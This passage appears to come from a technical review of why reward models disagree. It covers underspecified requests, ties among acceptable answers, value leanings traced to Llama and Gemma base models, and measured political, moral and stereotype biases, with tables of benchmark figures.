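| Pairs | Detail supplied | UltraRM | Mistral RM | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | None | 52.3% | 51.0% | 97% |
| Constructed | The user's situation | 77.3% | 74.9% | 48% |
| Constructed | A one-sentence criterion | 87.6% | 86.7% | 26% |
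| Chatbot Arena | None | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's guess | 78.7% | 79.3% | 42% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's guess after seeing the vote | 85.8% | 85.9% | 28% |

In the constructed pairs, reward models have much less room to disagree when the request directly states what matters to the user. Describing the user's situation reduces that room by less. The maximum possible disagreement doesn't show how much the models disagreed before this information was added, since two models with the same defaults could have agreed all along.

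On the real pairs, GPT-4's guess barely helped. Either the guess was wrong or the vote didn't depend on a missing detail, and the data don't show which. The last row isn't a fair test, because GPT-4 was told beforehand which response had won.

A reward model can also ignore the added detail. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, UltraRM should have reversed most of its choices. It still matched the original votes on 71.9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. So if two models still disagree after detail is added, researchers have to check that both models responded to it before ruling out ambiguity as the cause.

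Jia and colleagues report the strongest results. They had GPT-4o read each LMArena pair and write two sets of criteria, one favouring each response, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the response that fitted the criteria it was given. On new topics, the model was right 97.0% of the time when the criteria favoured the user's actual choice and 97.5% when they favoured the other response. The same base model trained without criteria scored 64.6% and 35.4%, which add up to 100% because it picked the same response whichever one was the target. An 8-billion-parameter version with criteria was about as accurate as the smaller one, so the two could disagree on at most about 5% of pairs.

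This is weaker evidence about ambiguity than it appears, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses. If one response is short and the other long, "prefers concise answers" nearly identifies the preferred one. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the added context states which response is preferred. Such context would produce agreement on any pair, whether or not the request was ambiguous.

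The models with 97% accuracy also read the two responses side by side. When Jia and colleagues trained a version that scores each response separately, as an ordinary reward model does, its accuracy was 78.4% and 76.0%. Two models that are each 78.4% accurate could still disagree on up to 43% of pairs.

Real users often want things that conflict, so even a complete request can leave room to disagree about which of them matters more. When Jia and colleagues replaced some of the criteria with ones that favored the other response, GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge fell from 89.3% to 72.1%.

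The most direct test measures agreement before and after adding the missing detail. Malaviya and colleagues ran this test with five AI judges rather than reward models. Language models wrote follow-up questions and answers for each query. For "Is coffee good for you?", these might establish that the user has hypertension. The judges compared the same two responses with and without the follow-up questions and answers.

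When judges were given the details missing from requests, the share of judgements that matched the majority rose from 64–73% to 75–81% across three pairs of language models. Five judges choosing between two responses by coin flip would score 69% on this measure, ignoring ties, so the judges started close to chance. Missing details therefore caused some of their disagreement, but even at 81%, about one judgement in five went against the majority. Agreement among human judges rose by only 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

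The added information also changed which model's responses the AI judges preferred. They favored Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without it, but favored GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they judged the same responses with it. Across all the comparisons that included context, judges also mentioned surface features such as style, tone and length less often in their explanations, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some apparent conflicts over style may therefore arise because judges have little information about what the user wants.

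More detail doesn't always increase agreement among judges. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed 78% of the time overall, and slightly less often on prompts tailored to a particular user. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that adding expert knowledge to the scoring criteria raised agreement by 22% in education but lowered it in subjective fields. Even when agreement rises, the judges may be converging on the wrong reading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

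### Several acceptable answers, one label

Reward models learn their default readings from labels that mark one response as the winner, even when annotators would have accepted both. Both responses seem to be acceptable for most everyday requests. In a study by Jia and colleagues, two annotators checked 50 of the LMArena pairs and found both responses acceptable more than 92% of the time.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either date can be right. If the labels accept only one date, a reward model learns that the other is worse. A second model, trained on labels from people who had the other event in mind, would learn the opposite.

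In a test of how often this might happen, 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority approval, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that most judges found acceptable.

That figure mostly reflects the participants' willingness to accept 65% of all responses. If each verdict had been random and independent at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved responses. It is more telling that 41% of the prompts had no single most accepted response. On those prompts, the label depends on how the developer breaks ties, so two developers with identical votes could train their reward models on different winners.

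Chua and colleagues didn't train any reward models, so this remains a prediction. Their prompts also mix missing details with differences in values. A user could clear up the independence question by saying which event they mean, but that kind of detail wouldn't settle how to show solidarity with Gaza at work, another of their topics.

Forcing annotators to pick one response can also create a conflict that isn't in their views. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the responses a person finds reasonable from the one they pick when they must choose. Suppose 60% of people accept both A and B, 20% accept only A, and 20% accept only B. If those who accept both pick A four times out of five, A gets 68% of the votes. If a different labelling interface leads them to pick B four times out of five, A gets 32%. The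 ideal margins are then 0.75 and −0.75, so two reward models would learn opposite preferences from the same mix of views. If annotators could mark every acceptable response, they would give the same answers in both cases.

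## Moral values and the choice of base model

Some disagreements would remain however much detail the user gave. One person will say the greatest thing in the world is "love" and another will say "freedom", and neither has misunderstood the question. Reward models also differ on this question, and two papers by overlapping teams at Oxford trace part of the difference to the base model, which developers tend to choose for its performance.

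### Scoring every one-word answer

In the earlier paper, Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search, which uses a reward model to score every possible one-token answer to a question. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. Most tokens make no sense as answers, since the vocabularies include word fragments, computer code and emoji. But sorting the scores gives a complete ranking without anyone choosing in advance which answers to compare.

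The ten reward models came from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The table gives each model's rank in January 2025 and the answer it scored highest, ignoring capitalization.

| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | love |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 3 | love |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 5 | love |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 10 | life |
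| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 11 | love |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 12 | love |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 17 | love |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 19 | freedom |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 20 | love |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 31 | love |

Eight of the ten models put "love" first, including four of the six built on Llama, so the model that put "freedom" first is an exception even among Llama-based models.

The models disagree more about answers further down the list, and about other sets of answers. When they scored things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, while GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first and ArmoRM the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

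### How much the base model explains

Christian and colleagues then asked what makes two models' token rankings similar. Across the 45 pairs formed by ten models, they tested whether the rank correlation was higher when the two models shared a base model or a developer, or were close in size or RewardBench rank. Each factor predicted similarity when tested alone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model is associated with 27% of the variance.

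That figure describes how similar whole rankings are, so it doesn't mean that the base model causes 27% of conflicts. The base model's effect is also hard to isolate, because in this sample the choice of base model is correlated with RewardBench rank and model size. The three highest-ranked models all start from Gemma and the next six all start from Llama, so two models with similar ranks usually share a base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. When Christian and colleagues put all four factors into one regression, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all the explained variance, and the base model's contribution was no longer statistically significant. Ten models are too few for this analysis to separate the effect of the base model from that of rank, but controlled training runs can do so, and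 the 2026 paper includes some.

### Asking for the worst thing

A model may score "freedom" highly because it treats freedom as good, or only because it scores the word highly whatever the question. One check is to ask for the worst thing ever. If a model placed every word on a single scale from bad to good, its ranking for "worst" would be the reverse of its ranking for "best".

The actual rankings were not the reverse of each other, because many tokens scored badly on both questions. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

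The question also changed which words the models separated most sharply. For "greatest", the scores of eight of the ten models rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", five showed the opposite pattern. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators choose only the better response, which may leave reward models imprecise about bad answers. Two models could therefore agree much more closely about the best answers than about the worst.

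Names of identity groups scored very low. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question. Among about 7,500 Wikipedia items, website users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. A search for the worst-scoring short answers found "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If a model had learned to rate a group negatively, it should score the group's name highly as an answer to the "worst" question, so avoidance of the subject seems a better explanation. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe. ArmoRM's lowest-scoring answers include both "Democrats" and "Republicans", which fits this explanation.

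This is a serious fault, but it probably isn't a large source of disagreement between models, because an average rank of 6,591st is possible only if most of the ten models rank the item near the bottom.

### Agency and communion

In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with more prompts and a fixed list of words. They wrote 27 versions of the positive question by combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word, and they wrote another 27 that asked for the worst thing. The same ten reward models then scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text.

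The first dictionary covers agency and communion, which psychologists call the Big Two. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good.

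The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, they would overlap a lot, and a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring responses, so the top of each ranking matters most. The ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. So even the Llama-based models, which lean towards agency, have more communion words at the top. The two groups weight these values differently, but neither rejects the values the other favours.

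The results are less clear for the second dictionary, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts moral words into authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference over care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever group ranked the words higher as the best thing in the world also ranked them higher as the worst. This looks like a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a difference in moral values.

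The groupings don't match a political divide either. Moral psychologists tend to associate care and fairness with liberals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with conservatives, but each group of reward models has a mixture of the two.

### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

If reward models get these leanings from their base models, the base models should show them before any reward training. Base models don't produce reward scores, so Christian and colleagues compared the next-word probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 Big Two nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the difference reversed on the negative questions. The pattern appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

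They then turned the difference between two language models into a reward score. In the standard theory of RLHF, training a language model against a reward r changes the probability of a response from p to a new value, q, in proportion to

p × e^(βr)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for the reward gives

r = (1/β) × ln(q / p) + a constant

The formula works for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. If p comes from Gemma and q from Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Its highest-scoring words are the ones that Llama favours most relative to Gemma.

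In practice, very rare tokens spoil the calculation. Suppose the probability of "Freedom" is 10% in one model and 40% in the other, while that of some fragment of code is one in a trillion and one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.4 for "Freedom" and 6.9 for the code, although neither model would ever produce the code. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

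score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.35, and the fragment of code scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten words ranked at the top of the list when the prompt had the same format as in training.

In a comparison of the small Gemma and Llama models on a question about values, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies, at 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score, −0.51, went to a pair of asterisks, the Markdown code that starts bold text, so the largest difference between the two models was in formatting.

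When Christian and colleagues replaced the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the 9-billion and 27-billion versions, the score for the asterisks shrank to almost zero, while the score for "Love" fell to −0.62 and −0.64. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. However, all 21 results come from one prompt, and models in the same family probably share much of their training data.

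The earlier paper contains another hint that word probabilities carry over into reward scores. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, and for several models this held after Christian and colleagues adjusted for positive words being more common. In principle, a reward model should score how good an answer is, regardless of how common its words are.

### Training on identical data

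The public reward models differ in size, data and training method as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used two datasets, one from Skywork with about 77,000 pairs and one called Unified Feedback with about 850,000. From Unified Feedback they took subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

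They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and scored the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing" question. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model's scores gradually rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores moved the opposite way, rising for "families" and falling for "accuracy". The gap narrowed over the first four saved versions, then stopped narrowing with more than half of the training left.

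The models were still learning at that point. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model's ranking of tokens had a Kendall's tau of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight would still change order. The difference between agency and communion persisted even though many other token rankings changed.

The amount of data mattered more than its source. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models at the end of training was smaller when they were trained on more pairs, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring them close together. Many public preference datasets are smaller than that.

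The gap may be less persistent than it appears in this experiment, because Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the reward models may have stayed closer to their base models than they would have with full training. They also fixed the random seed, so the results don't show how much the gap varies from run to run. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap as a whole, though, because it had the same direction in the public models and in the base models' own word probabilities. Changing only the pretraining seed is also enough to increase disagreement, and base models from separate companies differ by much more than that.

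Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. The first comes from an exploratory run with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. During training on the Skywork data, the gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't narrow and may have widened. After 106,000 pairs from the other dataset, the Qwen-based model still differed from the other two.

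The second exception involves two of the public models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Their developer trained both on about 632,000 preference pairs and then on the Skywork data, and a large gap remained. This exception is weaker than it seems, because the GRM method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text during training, and Christian and colleagues note that this could also preserve the base model's leanings. A fair test of whether 632,000 pairs are enough would use ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

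### Why preference data leave the gap in place

A preference dataset can change a reward model's values only if the preferred and rejected responses in its pairs express different values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that in standard preference datasets, the preferred responses take almost the same mix of positions on value-laden topics as the rejected ones.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. When both responses speak warmly of family, whatever the model adds to their scores for that warmth cancels out, so training does little to change it. The model learns which response is clearer or more complete, but keeps its initial preferences about family. This explanation for the reward models' behaviour is an inference, because Bhatia and colleagues studied language models, not reward models, though one of the methods they tested uses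 a loss of the same form.

It would also mean that the threshold of 100,000 pairs depends on what the pairs contain. When Bhatia and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the preferred and rejected responses did express different values, preference training changed the language models' positions. A few thousand pairs of that kind might narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma more than 100,000 ordinary ones.

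They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example responses before any preference training, set the model's positions most strongly. This complicates the word "pretraining" in the title of the 2026 paper, because the reward models in the controlled runs started from models that Meta and Google had already fine-tuned this way. The raw pretrained versions show the same leanings, so fine-tuning can't be their only source, but it may have strengthened or weakened them.

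Language models show a similar persistence. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models choose a reply in situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to informing the friend and to making the friend feel good. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two preference datasets with two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The dataset had some effect, but the Qwen model remained more informative than the Llama model in every combination of dataset and training method.

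This agrees with Christian and colleagues about persistence, but not obviously about values. In their runs, the Qwen-based reward model had the strongest preference for words like "love" and "friendship". In the cake test, the Qwen model generally gave less weight to the friend's feelings than the Llama model did. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two tests used different sizes of Qwen, and one examined reward models while the other examined language models. Still, a model's score for the word "love" seems to be a poor guide to how much weight it would give a friend's feelings.

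### From one-word answers to moral disputes

Preferring "freedom" to "love" is a difference in values, but it isn't a moral dispute. Two people can give different answers to the "greatest thing" question and still agree about abortion, immigration and how to treat animals. In a moral dispute, people object to the other side's answer, and few people object to either word. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models also differ mainly in emphasis, since both rank plenty of communion words near the top. That difference could decide a close case, such as whether to advise someone to take a job far from their parents, but neither paper tests such cases.

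Reward models are also trained mostly on sentences and paragraphs, so they have to extrapolate to score a one-word answer, and their starting weights should matter most when they extrapolate. Exhaustive token search may therefore measure the base model's influence where it is strongest. The gap left after training on the same 77,000 pairs might be much smaller on ordinary paragraphs.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short responses limit what they can study. The first of their two replies is that results on longer responses look similar. In the 2025 paper, they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a response to raise or lower its score. The highest-scoring short answers it found to the "greatest thing" question were versions of "LIFE" and "LOVE", and a longer one praised "authentic Love".

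This reply is weaker than it sounds. The paper names only GRM-Gemma2-2B for these searches, and a search on one model can't show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer responses. The difference could even disappear there. Once the prompt no longer required one word, a garbled response saying roughly that there is no universal best thing scored 9.3, almost as much as the 9.7 for the answer about love. If other reward models also score that kind of answer highly, they could agree on a noncommittal paragraph while disagreeing about which single word is best.

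The second reply is that the findings hold across prompts. The first paper used three prompts and the second used 54, with consistent results, so the leanings don't depend on a quirk of wording, such as the word "greatest". But the 54 prompts are rewordings of one question and its opposite. They don't include questions about what someone should do, or cases where freedom and love conflict.

Neither paper compares values with style or ambiguity, which is the larger gap. Changing the base model could cause as much disagreement about bullet points as about freedom. The pair of asterisks at the bottom of the list for the two smallest models suggests this is possible.

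Christian and colleagues have published the reward models from their controlled runs. The Llama-based and Gemma-based versions share their preference data and settings, so anyone could have both score the same full-length responses and compare how often their rankings reverse on contested prompts, underspecified requests and prompts where the responses differ only in style.

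## Political and social opinions

Reward models don't necessarily disagree about abortion, immigration or gun control, even though people argue about these subjects more than about "freedom" or "love". As with lists, a small majority among annotators can become a unanimous preference among reward models. If ten models each learn that 55% of people prefer one answer about immigration, all ten will score that answer higher. Models could also agree because their developers gave annotators similar guidelines, or because their base models learned from much the same web text.

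Two reward models can also match the same group's opinions equally often without preferring the same answers. Suppose liberals prefer the left-leaning answer to each of three questions and conservatives prefer the right-leaning one. One model scores the left-leaning answer higher on immigration and gun control, and the right-leaning answer higher on taxes. Another scores the left-leaning answer higher on immigration and taxes, and the right-leaning answer higher on gun control. Both match liberals on two of the three questions, but they disagree with each other on gun control and taxes.

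### Turning scores into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the views of different groups of people. Many of those views came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Elle gave each reward model a question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, and repeated this for every choice. The softmax function then turned the scores into a distribution:

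P(answer c) = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers)

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The matching distribution for a group is the share of its members who chose each answer. Closeness between the two is

closeness = average over questions of (1 − D / D_max)

where D is the distance between the distributions and D_max is the largest distance possible. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

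The survey answers usually have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", so Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares would have to move along the scale. For the conversations in PRISM, whose responses have no order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

D = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

Here P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over the answers.

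On PRISM, closeness to respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two OpenAssistant models built on Pythia, an open language model. Closeness varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

Yet the models ranked the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 across income groups and 0.83 across political parties, but only 0.30 across ethnic groups. On PRISM, the correlations within demographic traits were generally lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

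### What score scale can explain

Elle did not adjust for the scale of the scores, and the softmax is very sensitive to it. The table shows the closeness of four possible reward models on a question that splits people 60 to 40.

| Margin for the more popular answer | Model's distribution | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60–40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 98–2 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 50–50 | 0.91 |
| −0.4 | 40–60 | 0.83 |

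The first two models rank the answers the same way but on different scales, and their closeness scores differ by 0.43, more than twice the gap between Beaver and the Pythia model. A model with no preference scores 0.91. Even the model that prefers the less popular answer scores higher than the one that prefers the popular answer by a wide margin.

So scale alone could produce the range from 0.732 to 0.930, and models' scales can differ by enough to do so. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that swapping "he" for "she" in sentences about occupations changed one reward model's score by an average of 27 points and another's by 0.002. To separate scale from opinion, a researcher could multiply each model's scores by the constant that brings that model closest to the respondents, then compare the models again.

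Scale also complicates the finding that the models favour the same groups. Elle reasons that independent preferences would give every group a similar average rank, and a statistical test clearly rejected similar ranks. But some groups would rank higher even if the models had no opinions. A model that splits 50–50 on every two-answer question is 0.05 away from a group that splits 55–45 and 0.40 away from one that splits 90–10. Several models with nearly flat distributions would therefore all rank the most divided groups first.

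Decisive models would have the same problem. If a model picks one of four ordered answers at random, it will be 1.5 steps away on average from a person who chose an answer at either end of the scale, but only 1 step from a person who chose one of the two middle answers.

The actual rankings somewhat fit this pattern. People who identified with a party other than the main ones and people with incomes under $30,000 ranked high, while groups with more extreme ideologies ranked low. Some of the 0.67 may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread. Shuffling each model's scores among the answers to a question and repeating the calculation would show how much.

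Correlations across only a few groups also need careful interpretation. With only two citizenship groups, citizens and non-citizens, the correlation between two models is either 1 or −1. If five of the seven models put one group first and two put the other first, 11 pairs of models agree and 10 disagree, for an average correlation of 0.05. This matches the published figure, so the near-zero average is compatible with five of the seven models ranking the groups the same way.

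Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for, by adding a short biography, an instruction or a question and answer to the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it.

### A lean to the left

An earlier paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), measured political direction instead of distance. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for the test, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three public reward models tested gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The gap was widest for the largest model, UltraRM-13b, though the models also differed in training data and method.

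This is compatible with Elle's finding that reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, because a model's political leaning is a different measure from how closely its answers match a group's. Suppose a model puts 60% of its weight on the left-leaning answer to a question. It leans left, but it is closer to a divided group in which 55% choose that answer than to a liberal group in which 90% do.

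The two studies also used different material. OpinionQA includes questions about science and personal relationships, while Fulay and colleagues used only partisan statements. UltraRM-13b is the only reward model that clearly appears in both studies.

Tone may account for some of the leftward lean. In several of the published examples, the left-leaning statement is in favor of something and the right-leaning one is against it. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will bring jobs and sustainability, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. Reward models tend to score positive words higher, so they might score the left-leaning statement higher whatever its politics. Pairs in which the right-leaning statement has the more positive tone would test this.

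### Abortion, immigration and other individual questions

Fulay and colleagues also broke their results down by topic. Besides the three public models, they included reward models they had trained from Pythia to prefer true statements to false ones. Each number in the table is the sum of their overall political coefficient and the coefficient for that topic. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher.

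| Topic | Public reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Gun control | −0.72 | −0.05 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The scores in the two columns have different scales, so only their signs are comparable. The two sets of models lean the same way on five of these topics and opposite ways on the death penalty. The public models' lean to the right on taxation is small enough to be due to chance.

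These figures don't show whether the three public models agree with one another on immigration. Fulay and colleagues pooled the raw scores, so a model whose scores span a wider range counts for more than the others. Two models with the same average lean could also disagree on many pairs, just as two models with the same accuracy can.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared six models on ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of moral and cultural beliefs. Two were trained reward models from Skywork, and four were language models acting as judges. The researchers paired each survey question with a real user's prompt from PRISM, had GPT-4o write two replies that implied opposite views, and then rewrote the replies in 16 styles.

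The six models largely agreed on five of the ten questions. They preferred replies that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and all six leaned towards secular values overall. The survey's human respondents are much more divided. By Ghate and colleagues' classification, about 54% hold traditional values and 46% secular ones, though the split is roughly even partly because of how the classification works.

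The models differed most clearly on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Of the results here, this comes closest to a conflict over contested values, but it rests on very little material. Each survey question has only one matching prompt, so the abortion result comes from one conversation in different styles. One of the two replies about abortion may also be neutral, in which case the models could be disagreeing about whether an assistant should take a side. Four of the six models are judges, and the other two are reward models from the same developer.

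Style also affected choices that were supposed to be about values. Ghate and colleagues gave the models a profile of a user's values and preferred style, then offered one reply that fitted the values and another that fitted the style. When the models weren't told which mattered more, they chose the reply that fitted the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. Two models could therefore choose the same reply for its style even if they would judge its values differently.

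Chat models show similar variation between questions, although their answers depend on much more than a reward model. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured how liberals and conservatives rated the default answers of five chat models. Four were more popular with liberals overall, but on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the models' answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok's answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and affirmative action and more to conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes.

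### Moral norms and stereotypes

Many moral questions aren't contested. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* includes a test in which a man who can't find his toothbrush either buys a new one or uses his partner's without asking. The table gives the accuracy of the five reward models that the paper examines most closely on stories like this, on safe and unsafe responses, and on a broader set of ethical judgements.

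| Model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

Any two of these models can disagree on at most 22% of the moral norms pairs and 31% of the safety pairs. The limit for ethics is 58%, so they could disagree much more there, but the limit is that high partly because of how the test's questions are posed.

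The clearest case is a set of everyday actions, some morally acceptable and some not. In the original format, the prompt is a question about whether an action is morally acceptable, and the reward model scores a description of the action as the reply. On properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B gave the acceptable action the higher score only 39.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for InternLM2-7B, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 49.9% of the pairs. When the prompt was instead a request for a description of a morally acceptable action, their accuracies rose to 99.6% and 97.3%, so they could disagree on at most 3.1%. Almost all of the apparent moral disagreement came from how the two models scored replies to the odd original prompt.

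Results on stereotypes are more mixed. The StereoSet test starts with a sentence about a person, such as a Hispanic professor, and offers one continuation that fits the stereotype and one that contradicts it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured stereotypes about gender and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race the models split, with seven favouring the stereotypes and seven favouring the continuations that contradicted them.

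Even the agreement on gender depends on the test. Each pair of sentences in WinoGender mentions an occupation and differs only in the pronoun. Skywork-8B preferred "she" to "he" in 27% of pairs and Eurus-RM-7B in 65%, so they disagreed on at least 38%. Across the wider pool, this share ranged from 22% to 77%, so the two most extreme models disagreed on at least 55%.

Some of these choices are fragile. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of the five main models' decisions. Scoring the same inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20%, because some models scored the pronouns almost equally.

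Elle found similar variety on another test, with questions such as which of two men probably planted a bomb and "unknown" as a possible answer. Beaver never scored "unknown" highest, while the two Pythia models tended to. These results depend only on which answer scored highest, so differences between the models' scoring scales can't explain them.

### Why a better benchmark score doesn't mean less bias

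Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics. But their correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be due to chance, and they had almost no relation to pronoun preferences. RewardBench hardly tests for social bias, so a model can improve its ranking without learning anything about gender.

An overall bias score can also hide biases that cancel out. Skywork-8B looks neutral on StereoSet as a whole, where it chose the continuation that contradicted the stereotype 49% of the time, but the figure was 36% for gender and 60% for religion.

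Avoiding stereotypes isn't always a sign of good judgement. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data designed to reduce bias, contradicted racial stereotypes 70% of the time. But when the alternative to a stereotype was an irrelevant sentence, it chose the irrelevant sentence 69% of the time. A model like this may just be avoiding sensitive subjects. It would disagree with a model that rewards relevance, even if both rejected the stereotype.

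RewardBench scores predicted avoidance of racial stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation disappeared among models built on the same family of base model, so it mostly reflects differences between families. Christian and colleagues found that the base model also seems to influence how reward models weigh agency and communion.

### Shared labels and shared pretraining

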